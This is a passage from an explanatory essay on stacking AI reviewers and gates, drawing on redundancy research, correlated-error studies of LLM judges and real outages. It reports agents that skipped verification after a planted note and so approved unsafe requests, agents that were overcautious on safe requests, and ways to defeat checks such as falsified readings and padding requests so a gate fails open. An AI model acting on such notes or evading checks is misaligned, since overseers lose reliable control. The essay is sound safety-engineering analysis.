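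Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, attributes this to two properties. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. When a system has both, small failures can combine and spread before anyone works out what is happening. Safeguards add parts and connections, so they can create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

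The company's ring of services has a mild version of both properties. If engineers take the watchdog offline for a long weekend of planned maintenance, its lease lapses and deletions stop, as they should. Backups then pile up until they fill the live database's disk. The earlier cut sets don't include this accident, because none of the five services has malfunctioned and nobody has deleted anything. Dulac and colleagues note that working components can cause accidents by interacting in unsafe ways.

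They still find Perrow too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the connections between its parts. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors with limited handovers, and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Without adding another AI model, the backup company could loosen its system by keeping a few weeks of spare disk space, or avoid some deletions by moving old backups to cheaper storage.

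Dulac and colleagues list interlocks among the better remedies, but an interlock built from five networked services adds plenty of complexity itself. Brooker (2019), a cloud engineer, offers a general test for redundancy: the complexity it adds must not reduce availability more than the redundancy improves it.

The same test works for safety. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 requests end in harm despite the existing checks. A new reviewer that catches 90% of those cases prevents nine of them, so it is worth adding only if its complexity causes fewer than nine new ones. With one case left, a further reviewer of the same quality would prevent a tenth as much harm as the first, but would probably add about as much complexity.

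### Guards who rely on other guards

After the September 11 attacks, the United States rushed to add guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that more guards could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons that apply to redundancy generally.

An added part can create a common-mode error, a fault that defeats all the parts at once. A new guard, for example, might secretly work for the attackers. If 1% of recruits were infiltrators, a force of five would have about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty about 18%. In software, each new reviewer with a connection to the gate gives an attacker one more route to it.

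Sagan calls his second problem social shirking, in which people take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, describes Sagan's numerical model of it and tries other assumptions. A single guard is 75% effective. In Sagan's version, each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn's alternatives multiply it by 0.85 or 0.95 instead. If a force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, the results are as follows:

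| Guards | Everyone loses 15 points | Everyone keeps 85% | Everyone keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard slightly weakens security and a sixth leaves the site defenceless, but under the mildest assumption, extra guards keep helping. Bunn points out that no public data showed which assumption was right, and suggests collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. He adds that Sagan leaves out some advantages of larger forces. Larger forces can require two people to be present for critical tasks, and guards who expect to win are more likely to stay and fight.

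Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether AI agents take less care when told that another service will check their work. Researchers could easily test this by giving an agent the same tasks with and without a sentence saying that a reviewer will examine each action, then comparing how many harmful actions it proposes. They could also test a reviewer by telling it either that its decision is final or that two more reviewers will follow. A language model doesn't get tired or bored, but it has learned from text by people who do rely on one another, so the result is hard to predict.

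People who work alongside AI checks can shirk. An engineer who must approve an action along with an AI reviewer may sign whatever the AI has approved without judging it independently, especially after a hundred approvals without an incident.

Sagan's third problem is overcompensation, or taking greater risks because one feels protected. Suppose the new reviewer catches 90% of the harmful deletions that used to get through. The company therefore lowers the minimum age for deleting a backup from 90 days to 30, and the agent proposes ten times as many harmful deletions. The company now loses as many good backups as before. The storage engineer who answered Wentworth also recognised this risk but treated it as secondary.

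Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three problems. Common-mode errors made the system less safe, and shirking made that effect worse. Overcompensation didn't make the system backfire. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about guards, so we can't use them to determine how strong the effects are in practice. Sagan's argument is a reason to measure the effects, and Bunn notes that Sagan did not recommend against adding guards.

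### What wrong refusals add up to

Even if extra checks caused no accidents and nobody relied on them too much, they would still block harmless work. If five independent checks must all approve a request and each wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones, the share that they block together is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

The total would be lower if the checks tended to refuse the same requests, and only 2% if they refused exactly the same ones. But checks that always agree add no protection beyond the first. Extra checks are useful only if they are somewhat independent, which also makes their false refusals add up.

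Harmful requests are usually rare, which makes the comparison worse. Suppose the company receives 10,000 requests, of which ten are harmful, and each check catches 90% of harmful requests. The first check blocks about nine harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. The other four can catch at most about one more harmful request, but they block another 760 harmless ones. About 99% of all refusals would then be mistakes.

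Added checks disrupt long tasks more than short ones. If each check independently refuses 2% of harmless actions, an agent that needs approval for twenty such actions has a 67% chance of finishing without a refusal when there is one check (0.98²⁰), but only a 13% chance when there are five (0.98¹⁰⁰).

People under pressure to get work done then have a strong reason to get around the checks. They can lower a reviewer's threshold, exempt the requests it refuses most often, or clear refusals without reading them. Some switch the checks off. Dung and Mai call what developers give up for safety a "safety tax", and expect developers to be more tempted to avoid it the higher it is. By their analysis, the techniques with the fewest weaknesses, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, also have some of the highest safety taxes, so developers may drop the most protective techniques first.

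Dulac and colleagues describe schedule pressure at NASA. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, shuttle staff received screensavers counting down to a launch for the International Space Station, while managers said that safety came first. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories. At any time, over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems, and it is easy to approve one more exception when they are that common.

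The company can also loosen its rule deliberately. If it accepts four approvals out of five, the false refusal rate falls from 9.6% to about 0.4%. The unsafe approval rate rises from 0.001% to about 0.05%, still far below the 10% of a single check. These figures again hold only if the checks make their mistakes independently. If all five read a catalogue that doesn't mention the fault, they could all approve deleting the last good copy, and the deletion would go ahead under either rule.

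## Whether checks fail together

Many of the calculations so far have assumed that checks make mistakes independently. People who want several AI reviewers hope this is roughly true, and sceptics doubt it. Much of the disagreement is about how strongly the checks' mistakes are correlated, which researchers have measured for separately written programs and for language models.

### How much a second check adds

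Suppose two reviewers must both approve a deletion. Each misses a harmful request with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. When *r* is 0 they miss independently, and when it is 1 they miss exactly the same requests. The chance that both miss a harmful request is

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is how often both reviewers would miss the same harmful request if their errors were independent, and the second is how much correlation adds to that. With *p* = 0.1, both reviewers miss 1% of harmful requests if *r* = 0, but 5.5% if *r* = 0.5. The second reviewer therefore catches 90% of what the first one misses when *r* = 0, but only 45% when *r* = 0.5.

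Correlation does more damage, relative to what independence predicts, when the individual checks are good:

| Each reviewer misses | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.21% | 0.51% | 1% |

At *r* = 0.5, the weaker pair misses 5.5 times as much as independence predicts, and the better pair about 50 times as much.

Safety engineers often account for duplicate components failing together with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its duplicates. Suppose a boiler has two identical pressure switches, either of which can shut off the burner. Each fails to respond 1% of the time, and the beta factor is 10%, perhaps because one technician sets both switches and sometimes sets both wrongly. The common cause then disables both switches 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time.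 Each switch also fails for its own reasons 0.9% of the time, so both fail this way at once 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, or eleven times the 0.01% expected if the switches failed independently.

A third identical switch would hardly help, because it could reduce only the 0.0081%. The 0.1% would remain however many switches were added, because the technician would set them all wrongly. To get below 0.1%, the owner has to reduce the beta factor, for example by having a second technician set one of the switches. For rare failures of two components, the beta factor has nearly the same effect as *r*.

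### Programs written apart

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing between the versions' outputs by vote. The method, called N-version programming, works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether they do.

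Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program reads radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 test cases, which differed between versions so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

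Six of the 27 versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. Eight versions failed at once on two cases.

One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which are in line if the angle is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of the two angles. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain such overlaps.

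Supporters of N-version programming, chiefly Algirdas Avizienis at UCLA and his former students, objected that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process, that the problem was small and that the testing was inadequate. They cited a project of their own in which teams wrote six versions of a flight-control program in six languages, and identical faults were rare. About four years after the journal paper, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Two programs with different errors can still fail on the same unusual case. Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, in which researchers had rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

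The reply is convincing on the statistics, but Knight and Leveson never claimed that voting was useless. In their data, a single version failed on average about 700 times in a million, and a majority of three versions failed about 40 times. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have failed about once. Voting therefore removed about 94% of the failures, but left about forty times as many as there would have been with independent versions.

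In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the screening. Over a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

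Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is much larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in the work of several agents. Another group of shared failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how to measure an angle.

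Voting helped again, reducing the mean number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed. The others failed about 416 times each on average, close to the maximum of 419. Presumably, in most of these groups, two members shared a mistake and outvoted the third.

### Language models that judge

A reviewer judges requests instead of writing programs, so experiments on models that answer questions or compare texts are closer to its work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions (71 models), when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a larger leaderboard (349 models), the figure was 42%, against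 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

This measure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, which is different from the *r* in the formula. Two reviewers that can only approve or refuse always agree when both are wrong, so they would score 100% whatever their correlation. For an interlock, the useful figure is how often both are wrong at the same time.

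Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct where it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025), which used a measure of similarity that adjusts for each model's accuracy, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. If the backup company's agent and reviewer are similar models, the reviewer may therefore accept the agent's mistaken reasoning because it would have reasoned the same way.

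Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation between checks' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality.

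In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses to a prompt. One group had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of instruction each. Another had three leading models from different developers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Both studies convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, that number is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

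| Judges | Material | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, seven families (Kohli) | Pairs of sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Ten judges made from five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | General responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Three leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | General responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same three leading models | Safety-related responses | 0.60 | 1.4 |

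On the general responses, the three leading models were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. The formula gives a similar figure, since with *p* = 0.08 and *r* = 0.56, two judges are both wrong on 4.8% of items, compared with 0.64% under independence. On the safety-related responses, the three models were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

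Using different developers did not help much. The average correlation between leading models from different developers was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's own models. This weakens the earlier suggestion that the company add a reviewer from another developer, if nothing else about the reviewer differs. He and Yu's varied panel did well, but its members also had different roles and instructions.

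The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. If these figures also held for harmful requests, a leading reviewer that misses 8% and a small one that misses 34% would together miss about 3.6%, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the small model would also refuse so many harmless requests that few companies would accept it.

These experiments suggest that AI reviewers share errors to a worrying degree, but the backup company can't take its value of *r* from them. None of the judges had to approve an action, read a catalogue or look anything up. Kohli deliberately included sentences that people disagree about, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. The studies also count every kind of mistake, whereas an interlock's safety depends only on how often both reviewers approve a harmful request.

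A low average correlation can also hide a weakness that judges share. Hossain and colleagues changed the answer key so that a group of judges with a shared weakness was wrong more often. The majority vote became less reliable, yet the average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made them look more independent. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) raises a related problem. A signal from a different source of evidence may be valuable in a small group of cases, but an average over all cases doesn't show this.

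### Four things that checks can share

Two reviewers with different names and accounts can still depend on the same things. It helps to examine these dependencies one at a time, because separating one leaves the others shared.

| What they share | How it could defeat both reviewers in the backup company |
|---|---|
| Model | Both take "archive" in a backup's name to mean that nobody needs it. |
| Instructions | The retention policy never mentions copies from before a fault, so neither looks for them. |
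| Infrastructure | The program that sends both of them the catalogue cuts off long entries, and the warning note is at the end. |
| Evidence | Nobody has written the note, so the catalogue is wrong before anyone reads it. |

Models are the most obvious of the four, and most of the measurements concern them. He and Yu's system cautiously assumes that reviewers from the same model family are highly correlated, up to *r* = 1, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

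Shared instructions can also make reviewers fail together. In the programming experiments, Ron and colleagues traced some shared failures to an ambiguous passage that every agent received. Changing the wording for each reviewer isn't enough to prevent this. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment in which the programmers worked from specifications in three different languages, but one person had written all three, so only the syntax was independent. In a better design, two people write the specifications separately and compare them before anyone programs. The backup company could do the same with its reviewers' instructions. If one author's draft protects copies made before a fault and the other's doesn't, the company will find the gap before it affects a review.

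Shared infrastructure is easy to overlook because it is not part of any check. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed when one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Each part may have been sound, but all three were in the same aircraft. In software, the shared element could be a server, a network or a small program that prepares the text for every reviewer.

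Evidence differs from the other three because neither perfect reviewers nor a gate with perfect rules can make up for false records. Sharing evidence therefore threatens both main approaches.

### A gate with its own meters

Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested this with a simulated electricity network. Solar panels raise the voltage on local power lines when they export electricity, so the operator caps their exports. An AI agent or another program can ask the operator to relax the caps. A request is unsafe if granting it would raise the voltage anywhere in the network more than 5% above nominal.

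The ordinary gate in this study is a fixed check based on physics. It estimates the current state of the network, simulates the change and approves it if every voltage stays within the limit. It also runs statistical tests for bad data. But it gets its data about the network from the same sources as the agent, including readings that the solar equipment sends through its manufacturers' cloud services.

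Xia ran 1,654 requests, all close to the limit, in a simulation whose true state was hidden from the gates. With unfalsified data, the ordinary gate worked well, approving 3% of unsafe requests and refusing 3% of safe ones. Xia then falsified the solar readings but kept them plausible enough to pass the bad-data tests. The gate approved 95% of the 147 unsafe requests in that part of the study, because it applied correct physics to a false picture of the network.

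A second gate added readings from customers' electricity meters, which reach the operator by another route. It worked as follows:

1. The gate runs the ordinary check and goes on only if the request passes.
2. It calculates where the change would raise the voltage most and reads four meters at those points.
3. It adds the expected rise to each reading. If any total exceeds the limit, it refuses the request.
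4. It applies a quarter or half of the change and measures the actual rise. If this differs too much from the expected rise, it stops and refers the request to a person.

Suppose the falsified data put the voltage at one house 3.4% above nominal, and the request would add 1.2 percentage points. The ordinary gate calculates 4.6% and approves the request. The second gate uses the meter reading, which is 4.1%, so it calculates 5.3% and refuses.

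Under the same attack, the gate with its own meters approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests, and none that would have exceeded the limit by more than about half a percent. With honest data, it refused 22% of safe requests, but every safe request in the study was within 1% of the limit. Before Xia added the fourth step, the gate refused 56% of the safe requests in the quarter of a percent nearest the limit and 1% of those in the quarter of a percent furthest from it. An operator whose requests are mostly routine would therefore have far fewer than 22% of them refused.

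The alternatives show why the source of the evidence mattered:

| What the gate did | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused with honest data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary check | 95% | 3% |
| Asked the solar equipment for its readings again | 94% | 3% |
| Kept a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Compared the meters with its estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Recalculated the result from the meters, then tried part of the change | 3.1% | 22% |

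Asking the same source twice barely helped, because it repeated the false readings. Making the gate stricter had serious drawbacks, and an attacker who knew the margin could still stay within it. Even the independent meters helped much less when the gate only compared their readings with its own estimate, because a difference large enough to change the decision could still be small enough to pass as ordinary meter error.

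Blending the meter readings into the estimate also worked less well than the direct check. When Xia set both methods to refuse the same share of safe requests, the blended estimate let through 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check 8%. The false readings still outweighed the true ones in the blend. Giving all solar readings much less weight reduced the blend's rate to about 10%, so blending can work, but the operator has to know in advance which source to distrust.

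The second gate also had a shared input, because it calculated the expected rise partly from what the solar equipment reported. Attacks designed for the gate exploited this to get 87% of unsafe requests approved. Xia changed the calculation to use the operator's own commands. Attacks designed for the corrected gate still got 20% of unsafe requests approved, compared with 78% for the gate that blended the readings. The 3.1% therefore applies to an attacker who aimed at the ordinary gate.

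Honest mistakes also led the gates to approve unsafe requests. When the records listed a solar unit on the wrong one of the network's three electrical phases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the gate with its own meters approved 12%. The meters helped less here because the gate used the same faulty records to interpret their readings, so they were not a fully independent check against this kind of error.

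### Agents that read the meters themselves

Xia then let three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, propose the changes. They had tools to estimate the network's state, simulate a change and read the meters, and each tool's output was labelled with its source. Under the falsified data, a simple script that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request. Without any gate, the models read the meters in 89–100% of runs, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests caused a violation.

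This is good evidence for showing agents where their information comes from and giving them a second source. But the models could skip the check. When a planted note said that no verification was needed, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all in the wrong places. Opus ignored the note. An enforced gate with independent meters blocked all three approvals. When applied to all the tests run without a gate, it removed seven violations and added none.

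The models' caution also limited them in safe cases with honest data, where they carried out only 68–76% of the requested increase. The trusting script, with the independent gate behind it, carried out 96%.

In another test, Xia offered the gate to Haiku and Sonnet as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Making its approval compulsory did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 in 164 unsafe cases when the check was voluntary and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Nearly all the violations occurred in cases that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of the faulty phase records, which compulsory approval does not correct.

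The study used one simulated network and one family of models. It ran 50 cases for each condition, so the differences between the models could easily be due to chance. The main result for the gates is based on more cases and agrees with the reasoning behind it.

### A source the proposer does not use

Xia's results support the design rule that a safety claim should be verified from a source the proposer does not use. For the backup company, the claim is that it could still recover its old data after deleting a particular copy. At present, the agent, the reviewer and the gate all rely on the catalogue, so if nobody has noticed the corruption, all three will be wrong in the same way.

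The company could instead restore one of the newer backups into an empty database, pick fifty old orders and compare their amounts with the payment provider's records. This would reveal corrupted amounts even if the backup loaded without error. If the amounts didn't match, the gate would block the deletion, even if the reviewer had approved it. The gate should also choose the orders, because an agent could pick fifty intact ones, even unintentionally.

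The company would have to trace where the payment provider's records come from. If it had bought a reporting service that copies the customer database every night, the two sets of amounts would match even when both were wrong. Refunds and corrected orders would also cause some false refusals, and every restoration takes time. The comparison may be worth running only before deleting a copy that nothing else closely duplicates, just as the network operator could take meter readings only for requests near the limit.

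This rule doesn't replace a reviewer. The payment records can show that the amounts are intact, but not whether the company has promised a court to keep a particular backup. Someone still has to read the correspondence to find that out, and a second reviewer who reads only the agent's summary of it would add little.

### Counting the requests that both miss

The company could settle the dispute for a given pair of AI reviewers by testing them on harmful requests specific to its deployment. It could collect some from past incidents and near misses, and build others on a copy of its storage system. It would then give every request to each reviewer separately, and count how many each misses and how many both miss.

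Suppose the company has 200 such requests and each reviewer misses 20. If they both miss the same 2, *r* is 0 and the second reviewer catches 18 of the first one's 20 misses. If they both miss the same 11, *r* is 0.5 and the second catches only 9. If they both miss the same 20, *r* is 1 and the second adds no protection on these requests. Dung and Mai describe this last case, in which safeguards always fail together.

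The correct answers used to score the reviews need to come from evidence the reviews did not use. Knight and Leveson point out that some earlier experiments treated an output as correct whenever two programs agreed, which hid the errors the programs had in common. An engineer who labels a deletion "harmless" after reading the catalogue could make the same mistake. The company can instead carry out the deletion on the copy of the system and try to recover the data.

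Small samples also limit what the company can conclude. If the two reviewers never miss the same request in 200 independent trials, the true rate of joint misses could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmful requests without one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability needed for life-critical systems, no practical experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. A company that only wants to know whether a second reviewer is worth eight cents a request needs much less precision.

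Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, and measuring again when the judges or the task change. The company should therefore keep its 200 requests and use them to measure *r* again when a developer updates the model behind either reviewer, because the old value no longer describes the pair.

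## When a check is slow, unreachable or wrong

The company's 200 test requests measure how well its reviewers judge on the day of the test. On other days a reviewer may take too long, stop answering, or judge worse than it used to. Someone has to choose in advance a rule for how the gate handles requests at those times, because the gate has only seconds to apply it.

### With no answer, block or allow?

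Suppose the gate has waited ten seconds for the reviewer and received no answer. It can fail closed and refuse the deletion, or fail open and rely on its other two conditions. People who favour failing closed point out that a missing answer is no evidence that the action is safe. People who favour failing open reply that most requests are harmless, so blocking them all is sure to cause damage, while the harm it guards against is unlikely.

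Both arguments can be right, depending on the size of the two losses. Suppose one deletion request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches 90% of those, and losing the last good backup would cost the company $1 million. Letting one unreviewed deletion through then costs, on average,

0.001 × 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900

A gate on deleting backups should fail closed, because keeping an unneeded backup for another day costs perhaps a dollar. A check on whether customers have used more computing than they paid for should probably fail open. If one request in 100 is over the limit and each of those costs the provider a dollar, failing open loses an average of one cent per request, and turning away a paying customer probably costs more.

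Failing open can seem to add little risk, even for deletions, if reviewers are rarely down. Suppose a company gets 10,000 deletion requests a year, ten of them harmful, and the reviewer fails to respond to 0.1% of requests. The reviewer already misses one of the ten harmful requests. Failing open would let through about 0.009 more a year, or about one extra harmful deletion per century.

That figure holds only if outages are unrelated to which requests arrive. An attacker can pad a request with so much text that the review takes longer than ten seconds, and a gate that fails open will then admit it, however reliable the reviewer normally is. This can also happen by accident, because the longest and most complicated requests take the most time to review and are the most likely to contain a hidden mistake.

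### Five services, 44 hours

Failing closed has a price that grows with the number of checks. If a deletion needs five services, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, all five are available together for

0.999⁵ ≈ 99.5%

of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so deletions are blocked for about 44 of them. With one required service it would be about 9 hours, and each further service adds nearly 9 more.

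Assuming that the services fail independently gives a pessimistic estimate of how long deletions are blocked. If all five services run on one server and fail only when it does, deletions are blocked for only 9 hours a year. Sharing a server therefore improves availability, although it is bad for safety.

The company could also keep a standby copy of each service and query it only when the main one doesn't respond. Each pair would then be unavailable for 0.1% × 0.1% of the time, and the whole chain for under three minutes a year. This calculation assumes that the two copies fail independently, and actual downtime can be much longer if they share a fault.

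For the backup company, 44 hours hardly matter as long as the disk has a few weeks of spare space, but they would matter a great deal to a company whose customers wait for each request to finish.

### A policy check that crashed in every region

Google Cloud had copies of its policy check all over the world when they crashed together on 12 June 2025. Requests to Google's cloud services go through a layer that confirms they are authorised and within policy, such as a customer's quota. A program called Service Control does part of this work, with a separate deployment and database in each region. Google's incident report, which a customer reposted in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives the sequence:

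1. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks. It introduced the code region by region, but no policy yet used it, so the faulty part never ran.
2. On 12 June, at about 10:45 Pacific time, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds.
3. The new code had no way of handling a blank field, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same data and crashed again.
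4. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes. Within forty, they had finished turning off the faulty code with a "red button" that its developers had included.
5. In some of the larger regions, the restarting programs all queried the database at once and overloaded it. Full recovery in one of these regions took up to two hours and forty minutes.

The quota check ran inside a program that other checks also needed, so when a bad quota policy crashed it, the other checks failed too and customers received errors. Nobody seems to have decided that a bad quota policy should stop all traffic.

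Google promised to split up Service Control so that each function "is isolated and fails open". Isolation would have contained this fault whether the quota check failed open or closed. Failing open is sensible for quotas, where a few requests over the limit do little harm, but dangerous for authorisation, where it would let in unauthorised users. Google did not specify which checks would fail open.

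The outage also stopped some of the systems meant to report it. Google's status page was down, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers lost their own monitoring too, because it ran on Google Cloud. A watchdog that runs on the same servers as the services it watches can fail along with them.

### One bad file and two versions of a proxy

Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had an outage on 18 November 2025 in which two versions of the same program reacted to the same fault in opposite ways. Its bot-management module uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person, and customers can write rules that block bots by score. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it considers.

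According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made the query that builds this file return duplicate rows. The file normally had about 60 features, but the new one exceeded the software's limit of 200.

The newer version of the proxy, the program that handles incoming traffic, crashed and returned errors. The older version stayed up, but it could not calculate scores and gave every request a zero, the "bot" end of the scale. Customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real people, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing. If zero had been at the "human" end, the same default would have admitted every bot.

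Whether the older proxy failed open or failed closed for a given customer therefore depended on how that customer had used a number that no longer meant anything. A separate value for "no score" would have let customers decide what to do when the check was missing.

Other Cloudflare products lost something they relied on that day, and they responded in several ways:

| Product | What happened | Consequence |
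|---|---|---|
| Newer proxy | Returned an error | Visitors could not reach sites that depended on the bot module |
| Older proxy | Gave every request a score of zero | Rules against bots blocked people |
| Access, which controls logins to companies' applications | Refused most new logins but left existing sessions alone | Nobody got in without a check, and people already logged in kept working |
| Email Security | Filtered mail without one source of data on senders' reputations | Spam detection was less accurate, with no critical effect on customers |

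Letting people keep their access on the strength of a recent check was a reasonable compromise. Someone who had passed an hour earlier was probably still entitled to access, but someone whose rights had since been withdrawn might also have kept working.

The fault was hard to diagnose because it was intermittent. The system built a new file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers initially suspected an attack. At 13:05 they switched two internal services to the older proxy because it returned meaningless scores instead of errors. By 14:30 they had distributed an earlier version of the file that they knew was good, and most traffic was flowing again.

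### A health check that hid a working service

In October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook's engineers issued a command to assess the capacity of the network linking the company's data centres, and it disconnected all of them. Facebook (2021), now Meta, explained that an audit tool should have blocked the command, but a bug stopped it from doing so. Communications of the ACM asked for more detail and got none, so it isn't public whether the tool approved the command by mistake or returned no result and let it through.

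A second protective mechanism then made the damage worse. Facebook's domain name servers, which supply the addresses of its sites to other computers, could no longer reach the data centres, so they withdrew the announcements that the rest of the internet uses to reach the servers. This made the servers unreachable "even though they were still operational", as a Facebook engineer put it.

Withdrawing is a good response when one location loses its connection, because traffic can go to the others, but a bad one when every location has the same problem. A common safeguard is to limit how many servers may withdraw at once and keep the rest in service, because a fault that affects all of them is probably not in the individual servers. The backup company's watchdog needs no such limit for deletions, because they can all stop safely, but it would need one if it could also shut down the live database.

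### What AI filters do when they time out

Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes a filter on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. Classification models check the user's prompt and the language model's reply for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering".

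The filter on the reply therefore fails open. The response has status code 200, which normally means success. In Microsoft's sample, the finish reason is "length", which can also appear on replies that have passed the filter. The only sign of trouble is an error object in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for it.

A developer can make the filter fail closed with a few lines of code that discard any reply containing the error, but one who checks only the status code will treat an unfiltered reply as a filtered one. In a chatbot, this might let through an occasional offensive sentence. The default deserves more thought for an agent, because the unfiltered reply may contain a command.

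Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews an agent's actions instead of the user, takes the opposite approach. Anthropic's error reference for the program distinguishes several ways of not getting a verdict:

| Why there is no verdict | What happens to the action |
|---|---|
| The classifier's model is unavailable, overloaded or too slow | It gets no automatic approval, and the agent usually tries again |
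| The classifier's reply is unreadable | It gets no automatic approval, and another attempt usually succeeds |
| A separate safety filter refuses to process the conversation | Claude Code denies it and instructs the agent to go on with other tasks, since retrying won't help |
| The conversation is too long for the classifier | The user decides, or the action does not run if no user is present |

Another version of auto mode runs the review on Anthropic's servers. It denies any action that gets no verdict and stops the agent's turn after ten of these denials in a row. Earlier releases denied each such action immediately but never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep making requests that could not be approved.

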